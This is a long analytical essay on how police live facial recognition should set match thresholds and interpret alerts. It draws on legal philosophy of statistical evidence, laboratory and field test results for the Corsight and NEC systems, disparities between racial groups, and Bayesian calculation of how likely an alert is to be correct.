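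In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argues that mathematical methods conflict so badly with other values of a trial that courts should not generally use them, even if they made verdicts more accurate. According to McCauliff, one of his worries is that jurors who are told an acceptable risk of error will convict people they would otherwise acquit. Even if this worry is justified for juries, it is a weak reason to avoid numbers in automated recognition, because whoever sets a match threshold has already accepted some rate of error. Leaving that rate unstated only makes it harder to challenge.

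### Whether any ratio can justify harming an innocent person

According to the table, a probability above 99.9 percent would be enough to kill someone if killing the wrong person were 1,000 times as bad as missing the right one. Many people would reject that comparison at any ratio. The innocent man gains nothing from the capture of a thousand criminals, and on this view his right not to be attacked does not shrink as their number grows. If *A* includes everyone's gains and losses, punishing someone might also reassure a frightened public so much that *A* fell below zero, and the calculation would then favour punishing a man known to be innocent. The MIT notes list convicting such a man among the wrong answers the approach could give.

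But accepting no risk of harming the innocent in effect makes *A* infinite and raises the required probability to 100 percent, which no evidence reaches. McCauliff quotes a federal judge, Jack Weinstein, who pointed out that a 100 percent standard would mean no convictions. Even so, of the 171 judges in her survey who put a number on reasonable doubt, 21 chose 100 percent. Doing nothing also harms innocent people, including anyone the wanted man goes on to attack.

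The objection does justify two limits on how people use the formula. First, *A* should include only the harm that an action does, and should not be reduced by what others gain from a mistake. Second, reaching the required probability should be necessary for an action but not enough to justify it. A society can still decide that some actions, such as letting a machine kill a person because of a face match, are wrong at any probability, and the law of war has its own rule for cases of doubt.

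### The same rule applied 10,000 times

A system that must be 99 percent sure of a person's identity before it acts can still harm up to 100 misidentified people if it acts 10,000 times. The same one percent chance of error sounds small when an officer makes a single arrest.

The expected number of errors is usually lower, because most cases that pass a threshold exceed it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* with a magic ten-sided die that shows how likely a defendant is to be guilty: 10 percent for a 1, 20 percent for a 2, and so on. A court that convicts only above 80 percent convicts on a 9 or a 10, so it is right 95 percent of the time. Likewise, if the matches that pass a 99 percent rule are on average 99.5 percent likely to be correct, about 50 of the 10,000 people will be the wrong ones. This estimate depends on accurate probabilities.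 If matches labelled 99 percent are right only 95 percent of the time, about 500 people will be the wrong ones.

A system that mostly acts near its required probability does almost no good overall, however many criminals it catches. A defender of the formula can say that repetition changes nothing, since the 100 mistakes come with 9,900 correct actions. But if every match is exactly 99 percent likely to be correct and *A* is 99 times *B*, the harm from the mistakes cancels the entire benefit of the correct actions.

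Repetition can also make each mistake worse. A man who resembles someone on a watchlist may face the same brief stop every week, and the tenth stop harms him more than the first. An estimate of *A* from a single stop leaves this out. So besides a required probability, a rule for a system that acts often needs limits on the total number of wrong people and on how often the system may affect the same person. A limit of 10 wrong people in 10,000 actions, for example, requires the matches it acts on to be right 99.9 percent of the time on average.

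### Statistical evidence against an individual

Unlike the formula, courts distinguish between kinds of evidence that give the same probability. In a well-known example, a bus causes an accident. If a witness who is right 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's, a court may hold the company liable. If the only evidence is that the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area, a court will usually refuse. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) also discusses a case in which a thousand people attend a stadium event but only ten of them bought tickets. Any one spectator is 99 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, yet convicting someone on that probability alone seems wrong.

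Thomson argues that the witness's evidence is causally connected to the accident, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to the witness. The number of red cabs in town has no such connection to the cab that did the damage. She accepts that witnesses can be less reliable than statistics. But she objects that a jury relying on statistics alone is right only by luck, even when the probability is high, and she thinks it unjust to impose a penalty on that basis.

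Enoch and colleagues test whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper and concludes that their lottery ticket has lost holds a sensitive belief, because the newspaper would probably have printed their numbers if they had won. A belief based only on the long odds is not sensitive, because the person would hold it even if the ticket had won. A verdict against John also fails the test, because the court would have convicted him even if he had paid.

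They then deny that this failure should matter to the law in itself. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their own children: one whose convictions amount to knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, and accuracy should come first. Their own reason for distrusting statistics is practical. If the court will convict John because of what the rest of the crowd did, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. (Michael Pardo prefers a related test called safety. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against him and remain doubtful that theories of knowledge should shape legal policy.)

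Ahmed disputes an assumption common in this debate, that rejecting statistical evidence always reduces accuracy. In his model, a court can punish only a fixed number of gatecrashers, and witnesses and attendance figures each give it more than enough cases above an 80 percent threshold. Recognizing faces is a fairly stable skill, so witnesses' reliability varies widely, and many of those above 80 percent are far above it. People decide separately whether to pay, so the share of gatecrashers varies less from event to event, and the events above 80 percent are mostly just above it. With the distributions he picks, 93 percent of convictions based on witnesses are correct, compared with 87 percent of those based on attendance figures. A court that cared only about accuracy would then convict on witness evidence alone.

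His result depends on how the probabilities are spread. It doesn't show that testimony giving a 90 percent probability is better than a statistic giving the same probability, and a court that could rank every case by probability would do best to act on the most probable ones, whichever kind of evidence supports them. For face recognition, this suggests checking how far above the threshold the accepted matches usually lie.

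The dispute also matters less to an officer than to a jury, because a jury has to decide on the evidence it has, while an officer can usually look for more. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics alone can justify some actions, such as avoiding a deli with a bad record. Few people would object if an officer asked John for his ticket. US law also allows arrests on fairly general evidence. The Supreme Court held that police had probable cause to arrest all three people in a car where an officer had found cocaine, although nothing pointed to one of them in particular.

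### Whether a match is evidence about this person or about lookalikes

An image from a security camera is evidence about an individual by Thomson's causal test, because the culprit's own face produced it, but it is harder to say which individual. She imagines a witness who saw that the killer was one-legged, left-handed, entirely bald and extremely tall. The defendant, Mullins, has all four features, which only one man in ten million has. But among a billion men, a hundred would have them, so the probability that Mullins is the killer is 1 percent. The testimony is good evidence that a man of this description did it, but it doesn't distinguish Mullins from the other 99.

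A face match from a large database has the same weakness. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, describe earlier work in which the highest match scores for wrong people rose as a database grew, while the scores for the right people barely changed. For their own experiment, they chose eight men from a collection of police mugshots to play the culprit. They then searched sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for each man's closest lookalike, leaving out his own photographs. Participants studied pictures of the culprit and then saw lineups with the lookalike in his place, beside five other innocent men who resembled the culprit less. The larger the set, the more often people picked the lookalike, and the more confident they were. The lookalike was always innocent, so a stronger resemblance reflected only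 how many faces the software had searched.

Some matches do better under the sensitivity test. Enoch and colleagues think DNA evidence passes it, because police would probably not have found a man's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime. An alert from a small watchlist with a strict threshold is similar, because the system would most probably not have reported a match if the man at the camera had been someone else. A search with no threshold returns candidates no matter who committed the crime, so it fails the test.

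Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl reach a related conclusion about "cold hits", in which police with no suspect search a DNA database. They argue that the software's output may sometimes count as evidence about an individual. They use a test from the philosopher Martin Smith, which is whether an explanation would be needed if the evidence turned out to be misleading. A false match above a strict threshold on a short watchlist would need one, perhaps that the man has a twin or that someone attached the wrong photograph to the record, so such a match can be evidence about him. If the same software searches tens of millions of images and ranks a stranger first, that needs no special explanation, so the result is little more than a description.

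A match can pass these tests and still fall short of the required probability. The alerts at the station, for example, are sensitive to who is standing there, but most of them are wrong.

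## Measuring a system's errors and setting its match threshold

An officer can't learn the system's error rates by watching it work, because when the software misses a wanted man, nobody knows he was there. Testers measure the rates by sending people whose identities they know past the cameras and counting how often the software recognizes them, misses them or mistakes them for someone else.

### Sending known people through a real crowd

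The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight Apollo 4, the software that Essex Police use, on video from five days of live facial recognition by police in London and Cardiff in 2022. On those days, 401 volunteers joined the crowds, mostly hired extras along with some teenage police cadets. Each posed for a custody-style photograph and wore a badge with a barcode. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned the badge each time, logging 3,988 passes in total. About 132,000 members of the public also walked by, which gave the software a realistic workload, but the testers discarded the alerts they triggered because nobody could tell which were right.

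The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software against two watchlists. The first contained the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police photographs of other people, and the testers counted how often the software identified a volunteer correctly. The second left the volunteers out, so any alert on a volunteer was false.

| Match threshold | True recognition rate | False alerts in 3,988 passes | False alert rate, 180,000 images | Estimated rate, 18,000 images |
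|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts. Raising it by five points costs two or three percentage points of recognition.

These conditions made recognition easier. The volunteers' photographs were hours old, whereas a wanted person's may be years old. Staff had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, and all five days were sunny. Even so, the recognition rate at threshold 55 ranged from 84 percent on one day to 93 percent on another.

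A University of Cambridge trial in February 2025 gave a much lower figure. In the trial, 188 actors walked past cameras mounted on Essex Police vans in Chelmsford, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognized only 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory had run Corsight's algorithm on other forces' footage, while the Cambridge team tested it with the cameras and vans that Essex uses. That difference may explain much of the gap, but neither team has established whether it does. The force's ethics advisers told it to bring the two teams together to find out, according to the *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of ecda, a data partnership in the county.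 Until the gap is explained, Essex should plan on the lower figure, since it comes from the equipment the force uses.

An earlier test on the same 2022 footage shows how much street conditions affect recognition. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC NeoFace, the product that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. On the most crowded day it recognized 91 percent of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77 percent of shorter ones, probably because other people hid them from the camera. In Cardiff the heat made the cameras fail. The replacement recorded smaller faces at worse angles, and recognition dropped until the testers relaxed the settings for what counts as a usable face. When they relaxed those settings in London too, without changing the threshold, overall recognition rose from 85 to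 89 percent and false alerts rose from ten to twelve. Anyone who reports a result for a threshold therefore needs to report these settings too.

### The same number on two products' scales

NEC's default threshold is 0.60. At 0.62, the software recognized 82 percent of the volunteers and gave two false alerts, both on the same person. At 0.64, just 0.04 above the default, it recognized 79 percent and gave no false alerts in about 4,000 passes.

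A threshold of 0.60 in NEC's software and 60 in Corsight's produce different false alert rates. With the relaxed face settings, NEC's 0.60 gave a false alert rate of 0.30 percent against 178,000 images. Corsight's software would reach that rate at a threshold of about 52 or 53, and at 60 its rate is a sixth as high.

Essex Police made a mistake of this kind in an earlier impact assessment, which said the force would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts evenly spread across groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NEC test. In practice the force used 55. Copying the number would have made the setting stricter than necessary here, but with another pair of products it could just as easily make the setting too lax.

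Vendors also give advice in confusing terms. In Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, Corsight's president, Rob Watts, sensibly suggests that the setting should depend on the use. He says a shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year wants few alerts, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at footage even if the algorithm were "only 90 percent sure", a phrase that treats a match score as a probability.

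### How false alerts grow with the watchlist

The laboratory calculated the figures in the last column of the table. With 18,000 images, it would have expected less than one false alert at threshold 55 in the whole test, which is too few to measure, so it searched 180,000 images and divided the result by ten. This works because false alerts grow in proportion to the number of images as long as they remain rare.

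Seven false alerts in 3,988 passes is a rate of about 1 in 570. If the watchlist had a tenth as many images, the rate would be about 1 in 5,700, and with a hundredth as many, about 1 in 57,000. This scaling assumes that the larger and smaller watchlists have images of similar quality and show a similar mix of people. The true recognition rate hardly changes with watchlist size, because adding strangers doesn't affect how closely a wanted person resembles their own photograph.

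A false alert rate therefore means little without the size of the watchlist. On its website, Essex Police put the chance of a false alert at under 0.2 percent and equate this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 percent is one in 500. The 0.2 percent figure fits the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 images, while one in 57,000 fits its watchlist of 1,800. Essex's own watchlists in 2026 mostly held between 1,900 and 2,600 images, so one in 57,000 is much more accurate.

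### Differences between groups

At threshold 55, the seven false alerts came from an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, so chance could easily have produced the pattern. At 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences were statistically significant. Black women set off false alerts on 2.67 percent of their passes and white volunteers on none. Scaled to 18,000 images, the rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, well above the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000.

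This doesn't show that the algorithm treats groups equally at 55. Black women's measured rate there was 0.83 percent, five times the overall rate, and the ratio was the same at 50. Too few errors remained at 55 for a test to detect the difference. The group averages imply that one woman set off five of the seven alerts, which is too little evidence to judge how the whole group fares.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if they are too small to matter in use. A smaller test would make the first condition easier to meet because it would detect fewer real differences. The second condition is more useful because it takes into account how the differences affect people. With a watchlist of 2,000 images, even the false alert rate for Black women at threshold 50 would be about 1 in 3,400. The disparity could do serious harm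 with a very large watchlist, but it would rarely lead to a false alert with one of Essex's size.

Mansfield found a similar pattern with NEC's software. At a match threshold of 0.56, below the default, 22 of the 33 people who triggered false alerts were Black, though Black volunteers made 29 percent of the passes. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be, because both tests used the same volunteers and video and nearly the same watchlist.

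The Cambridge trial used different people. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with one in four of the actors. If errors fell on everyone equally, four or more of six would be Black about 4 percent of the time. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the Essex officer who authorizes deployments, nevertheless reports no disparity in incorrect identifications. Six people are too few to settle whether the system misidentifies Black people more often, but the other two tests make the Cambridge researchers' concern more credible than Jennings's claim of no disparity.

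A second disparity affects people who really are on the watchlist. In the Cambridge trial, the system's recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, a statistically significant difference. In the laboratory's test, the system recognized 94 percent of Black men and 86 percent of white men at a threshold of 55, though the laboratory could not rule out chance. A wanted white man is therefore more likely to pass undetected than a wanted Black man.

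Lowering the threshold reduces one disparity but increases the other. In the laboratory's test, lowering it from 55 to 45 narrowed the gap in recognition between Black and white men from eight percentage points to five, but also produced many more false alerts, most of them on Black women. The Cambridge team suggested going below 55, but the laboratory's figures support keeping it at 55, at least for a force with a large watchlist.

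### What zero errors proves

A test with no errors still leaves room for a real error rate. If the true rate is *p* and the *n* passes are independent, the chance of seeing no false alerts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* passes without an error, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

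At a threshold of 63, Corsight's system gave no false alerts in 3,988 passes. This result gives an upper bound on the false alert rate of 1 in 1,330 with 180,000 images, or 1 in 13,300 with 18,000. The laboratory's estimate of "below 1 in 20,000" is slightly stronger than the count supports.

The passes were not independent, either. Each volunteer walked by ten times in one day, and some faces are prone to false matches. One woman set off five alerts in about ten walks at threshold 55. When Mansfield searched still photographs, one volunteer matched five different strangers with scores above 0.60, and he could not find out why.

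The cautious approach is to count people instead of passes. With 401 people, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 1 in 134 with 180,000 images, or 1 in 1,340 with 18,000. The bound is even higher for a single group. The test included 60 Black women, so even with no errors at a threshold of 63, their error rate with 18,000 images could be as high as 1 in 200, five times the College of Policing's limit. Sending 4,000 people past once would give much stronger evidence than sending 400 people past ten times, but it would also cost more.

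Before its first deployments in 2024, Essex Police ran a trial with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. Jennings writes that the results showed this setting was safe, but gives neither the number of passes nor the size of the watchlist. Without those figures, the result can't be used to put an upper limit on the false alert rate. The force nevertheless chose a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory later counted 48 false alerts at 45, surely using a much larger watchlist.

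Counts from ordinary use involve far more people, but they are less reliable. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the vendor counted no false matches among 353,000 faces in the months after April 2026. If that count is right, the rule of three puts the false alert rate below about 1 in 118,000. But the system gave 173 alerts, and officers intervened after only 143 of them. If the other 30 were all wrong, the rate would be about 1 in 12,000. Those 30 may well have been right, but nobody can establish that without speaking to the people involved.

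The number of faces is uncertain too. Jennings reports four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces before the resumption, while the force's website gives the same four among "more than 108,000". The larger total is more plausible, since a single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces. But at the laboratory's rate, a watchlist of 2,000 images would produce about 50 false alerts among 2.6 million faces. The difference may be partly because the software counted many people more than once, and because Essex has proportionally fewer Black residents than the test had Black volunteers. Staff may also have missed or failed to record some errors.

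### NIST's results and the photographs behind them

NIST runs many vendors' algorithms on the same photographs, so its results are useful for comparing products. A University of Reading research blog reports that the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard each miss fewer than 1 percent of people, at a setting where 0.3 percent of searches give a false positive. Buyers should not expect error rates that low on a street. Corsight's software missed about one listed person in ten in the laboratory's test and one in two in Chelmsford. These are different algorithms and tasks from those on the leaderboard, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the images.

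Written evidence to the UK Parliament argues that benchmark photographs are unrealistically good, because the people who take them control the conditions, and that some groups still suffer more errors. Mansfield's test of still photographs shows what even small flaws do. In about 4,000 searches of 178,000 images, NEC's software ranked the right person first every time. But 13 of those correct matches scored below 0.653, the highest score for a wrong person, typically because of glare on glasses or shadows over the eyes. No single threshold could have accepted every correct match and rejected every wrong one. (Identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, the usual range for two pictures of the same person.)

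Claims about NIST results for particular groups need checking with NIST. Corsight told Essex Police that NIST had measured its false match rate at 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women, and called the difference of 0.0006 the smallest of any algorithm tested. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST holds no information to support those figures. Even if they were right, the rate for Black women would be more than twice the rate for white women, which is hard to see when the gap is given as a difference. The figures are also for comparing one face with one image. If a system compared each passer-by with a watchlist of 2,000 images, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 per comparison would flag about 86 percent of innocent people.

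### Choosing the threshold

A threshold is too low for an action if the weakest alerts it lets through do not justify that action. This can be true even when the average alert does justify it.

Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whether to change its match threshold. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), he advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 without an exceptional need. At 51, the system would recognize another 1.7 percent of listed people, but he doubted that this was worth a 0.23 percent rise in false alerts.

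The first of those figures holds for a watchlist of any ordinary size. The second appears to come from the 180,000-image watchlist, and with 2,000 images the rise would be about 0.0026 percentage points. Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras, along with ten who are on the 2,000-image watchlist. A threshold of 51 would give, on average, 0.17 more correct alerts than a threshold of 55, and 0.5 more false ones. About nine in ten of all alerts would still be right, but three in four of the additional alerts would be wrong. If stopping the wrong person is as bad as missing the right one, that error rate is too high to justify stopping people on the additional alerts. Taylor's advice therefore holds after the correction, though it might not if all ten people were suspected of planning a murder.

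A high threshold can also make the system miss people on the watchlist, and these errors are harder to see. After the October 2024 deployment, Essex replayed the footage at a threshold of 40. The system flagged four more people who looked like people on the watchlist, though staff could not be certain they were the same people.

### How thresholds go wrong

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
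| A force copies a vendor's default or another product's threshold | Nobody can produce a test of this software at this setting |
| An operator lowers the threshold | Alerts appear with scores below the approved setting |
| Poor photographs enter the watchlist | A few entries cause most of the false alerts, sometimes with high scores |
| The vendor updates the software | Replaying old test footage gives different scores |
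| The watchlist grows | False alerts per thousand passers-by rise although no setting has changed |

An operator who lowers the threshold may notice only the benefit. By the laboratory's figures, lowering it from 55 to 45 lets the system find between four and five more of every hundred listed people, but also produces seven times as many false alerts. The software should log every change and who made it.

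An update can improve a system and still make its old threshold wrong. Earlier versions of NEC's software recognized about 72 percent of listed people, with a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The version that Mansfield tested did far better on both measures. Operators should keep a recording of known people and test each new version on it before deploying it.

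### The Essex suspension

Essex Police recorded its first false alert in October 2024, about two months after live use began. Someone had loaded a thumbnail onto the watchlist instead of the original photograph, and the vendor changed the software to refuse such small images. Then, in August 2025, Jennings records three false alerts in nine days:

- On 18 August the watchlist image was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the software should have refused it.
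- On 23 August the image was of reasonable quality, and the match scored 55.19, barely above the threshold.
- On 26 August the image was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and the match scored 75.46.

The force stopped using the system that day. The last alert would have cleared even a threshold of 63, at which the laboratory saw no errors, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. On its website, the force now blames poor-quality images for all four false alerts. That explanation fits the two small images, and perhaps the side view, but not the image of 23 August.

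The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, carried out an audit in November 2025. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) confirms that Essex had already paused. The suspension is nevertheless often linked to the audit, and the public learned of it when the ICO published its findings in March 2026. The force gives two reasons of its own, the false alerts and the Cambridge results. Jennings cites both, while the force's later summary mentions only Cambridge.

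Deployments resumed in April 2026 with the threshold still at 55. The system now ignores live faces below 60 pixels, up from 50, and refuses watchlist faces less than 100 pixels wide. These limits exclude small images but not necessarily side views. The vendor also says it has altered the algorithm to reduce the disparity in recognition. The force's summary describes no new independent test of the altered version, so the published error rates may come from the older one.

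A force should decide before the first deployment what will make it suspend a system, and it can base one trigger on the tested error rate. If 0.4 false alerts are expected over nine days at that rate, three or more would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. That count is reason enough to suspend the system, as is a single false alert with a very high score that nobody can explain, or a new test in which some group's false alert rate exceeds the limit. After a software update, the force should keep the system out of use until the replay is done.

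Ending a suspension should require evidence that the repair works. Essex's 2024 fix was supposed to keep tiny photographs off the watchlist, but ten months later one got through. Before the system is restarted, someone should try to load a bad photograph and confirm that it is rejected.

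## From a match to the probability that it is the right person

A test measures a system's true recognition rate and false alert rate, but the officer at the station has to judge whether the man it matched is the right person. The probability that he is also depends on how many wanted people were in the crowd.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is easiest with odds. If three of every four alerts are right, the odds that an alert is right are 3 to 1. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

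Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true recognition rate and *f* the false alert rate. Of all the people who pass the camera, a share *b* × *t* are on the watchlist and set off an alert. Another share, (1 − *b*) × *f*, are not on it and set one off anyway. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that an alert is right:

odds after the alert = b/(1 − b) × t/f

*b*/(1 − *b*) is the odds that a passer-by was on the list before the system reported anything, and *t*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of an alert. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89 percent of people on the watchlist and, for a watchlist of 18,000 images, gave an estimated 1 false alert per 5,700 passers-by. Dividing 0.89 by 1/5,700 gives a likelihood ratio of about 5,070.

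| Share of passers-by on the watchlist | Probability that an alert is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 50 | 99% |

If one passer-by in 100,000 is on the list, about 19 of every 20 alerts are wrong, even though the software raises no alert for 5,699 of every 5,700 people who are not on it. For an alert to be 99 percent likely to be right, about 1 passer-by in 50 would have to be on the list.

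Even if the software misses many listed people, most of its alerts can still be right. If it recognized only 50.7 percent of listed people, as it did in Chelmsford, and the false alert rate stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 2,890. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an alert would still be right 74 percent of the time. The main drawback would be that the software missed about half the listed people who walked past.

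### London's record

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) published an annual report on live facial recognition in October 2025, covering the year from September 2024. The Register's *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* reports totals of 3,147,436 faces and 2,077 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), so the other 2,067, or 99.5 percent, were correct.

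The base rate has to be estimated, because nobody counted the listed people whom the cameras missed. The system made one correct alert for every 1,523 faces. In an earlier test, the software recognized 79 percent of volunteers at a threshold of 0.64, which the Met typically uses. If it also recognized 79 percent of the listed people who passed the cameras, roughly 1 face in 1,200 belonged to someone on the watchlist. That is over 80 times the lowest base rate in the table above.

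The false alert rate was about 1 in 315,000. The Met used to quote 1 in 6,000, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. At that rate the same crowds would have produced about 525 false alerts, and only 80 percent of alerts would have been right. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, so another force that buys the same software can't assume that 99.5 percent of its alerts will be right. If London's system watched a crowd with one listed person in 100,000, about 71 percent of its alerts would be right.

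### Who decided which alerts were false

The Met's own officers made these decisions. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in their judgment on a legal challenge to the force's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how trained officers compare the two images after an alert and decide whether the match is "viable". Officers didn't stop four of the ten people whose alerts they recorded as false, so they must have judged those four without speaking to them.

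False alerts recorded as true matches are harder to spot. Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen people set off an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that the force sometimes recorded these alerts as true matches without further checks. An arrest gives police a much better chance to establish who someone is. The Met made 962 arrests in the year and says none followed a false alert. If only those cases are counted as confirmed matches, at least 46 percent of alerts were right.

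The true figure is probably much closer to 99.5 percent, judging by the more detailed counts in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). From 6 January to 16 October 2026, the deployments produced about 2,880 alerts from 4.65 million faces. Officers recorded 17 alerts as confirmed false, and on that count 99.4 percent were correct. However, officers could not confirm another 49 alerts and recorded all of them as true. If all 49 were wrong, the share of correct alerts would fall to 97.7 percent.

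That is still a good result, but it would not meet a 99 percent requirement. The table doesn't include a definition of confirmation, and about a dozen alerts aren't in any of its four categories. An independent reviewer could remove much of the doubt by checking a random sample of the alerts that led to no arrest.

A small number of alerts also leaves some doubt about a system's accuracy. With ten false alerts in 2,077, the long-run share of correct alerts could be from 99.1 to 99.8 percent. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. By the rule of three, up to 5 percent of such alerts could be wrong in the long run.

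### Why police and critics quote different percentages

Police usually divide false alerts by faces scanned, while critics divide them by total alerts. The same ten false alerts in London are 0.0003 percent of faces and 0.48 percent of alerts. In February 2020, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The error rate was 0.08 percent by the police method and 87.5 percent by the critics' method.

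When the Met moved from trials to regular use that year, police said the cameras identified 70 percent of suspects, and the force's senior technologist said 1 in 1,000 faces triggered a false alert, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The station example has the same rates, and only 41 percent of its alerts were right. The Met could therefore have been right about its rates even if most of its alerts were wrong.

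A 2019 study had already found a low share of correct matches. Peter Fussey of the University of Essex observed some of the Met's trials in work that the force had commissioned. Of 22 matches that led officers to stop someone, 8 were correct. Officers had judged all 22 good enough to act on, so their review had not removed most of the errors. With only 22 stops, the long-run share could have been from about 20 to 57 percent. The software and its settings have since changed, so the finding describes only the system used in those trials.

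Critics' totals can also mislead by mixing old and new systems. In May 2023, Big Brother Watch calculated that 85 percent of the Met's alerts since 2016 (150 of 175) had been false. But 95 of those 150 came from the Notting Hill Carnival of 2017, where the system made one correct match. The group's own table lists 3 false alerts and 16 true ones from the start of 2022. The Met recorded 221 alerts at four sites around the carnival on 30 and 31 August 2026, one of them false. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* describes the same reversal across British forces, where false alerts outnumbered true ones from 2017 to 2020 but have been the minority every year since 2022.

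The percentage of faces that trigger a false alert measures how likely the cameras are to flag a resident by mistake, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the percentage of alerts that are correct. The critics are right that a stop should depend on this second figure, which the Met correctly says is now high for its cameras.

Neither percentage measures how the errors are distributed by race. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The imbalance would not be significant if about half the people passing the cameras were Black. If a third were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 3 times in 1,000.

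A watchlist with many Black faces could cause such an imbalance even if the algorithm were equally accurate for everyone, but innocent Black passers-by would be wrongly flagged either way.

### Most people flagged were not arrested

In the year to September 2025, 54 percent of the Met's alerts did not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most people flagged "were not wanted for arrest". The system may still have identified them correctly, because the watchlists include people whom police want to check, such as sex offenders under court orders. At the 2025 carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, but the other 27 may all have been correct matches too.

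The figure shows that a correct match often gives no grounds for an arrest. A barrier that locked on every alert would have held mostly people whom officers chose not to arrest. The arrest rate has since risen slightly. In 2026, about 1,500 of the 2,880 alerts, or 52 percent, led to an arrest.

### How the place and the watchlist change the answer

Base rates vary widely within one city. In four deployments at Leicester Square in 2026, the Met recorded 18 correct alerts among about 111,000 faces. Four deployments at Finsbury Park produced 55 correct alerts among about 32,000 faces, over ten times as many per face. If the false alert rate is the same in both places, about 1 alert in 45 is wrong at Leicester Square and 1 in 475 at Finsbury Park. An alert at Finsbury Park would then meet a 99 percent requirement, but one at Leicester Square would not.

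Shortening the watchlist doesn't always make an alert more likely to be correct. Removing 90% of the names at random cuts false alerts to a tenth, but it also cuts the number of listed people in the crowd to a tenth, so the share of correct alerts stays the same. Removing people who are unlikely to be in the crowd is more useful.

The Met's policy allows a deployment based on specific intelligence that someone will be at a location. Suppose there is an even chance that a particular man will walk past among 20,000 others. The base rate is only about 1 in 40,000, but the watchlist needs only his photograph. By the National Physical Laboratory's figures, a stranger would match it about once in 100 million passes, so an alert would be more than 99.9 percent likely to be right. The main danger would be a false match with a relative who looks like him.

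### Searching a large database

A search after a crime starts from a far lower base rate. Suppose police have an image of a culprit and search 10 million photographs, each of a different person, with an even chance that the culprit is among them. If he is, the software has a 90 percent chance of scoring his photograph above the threshold. Each other person's photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high.

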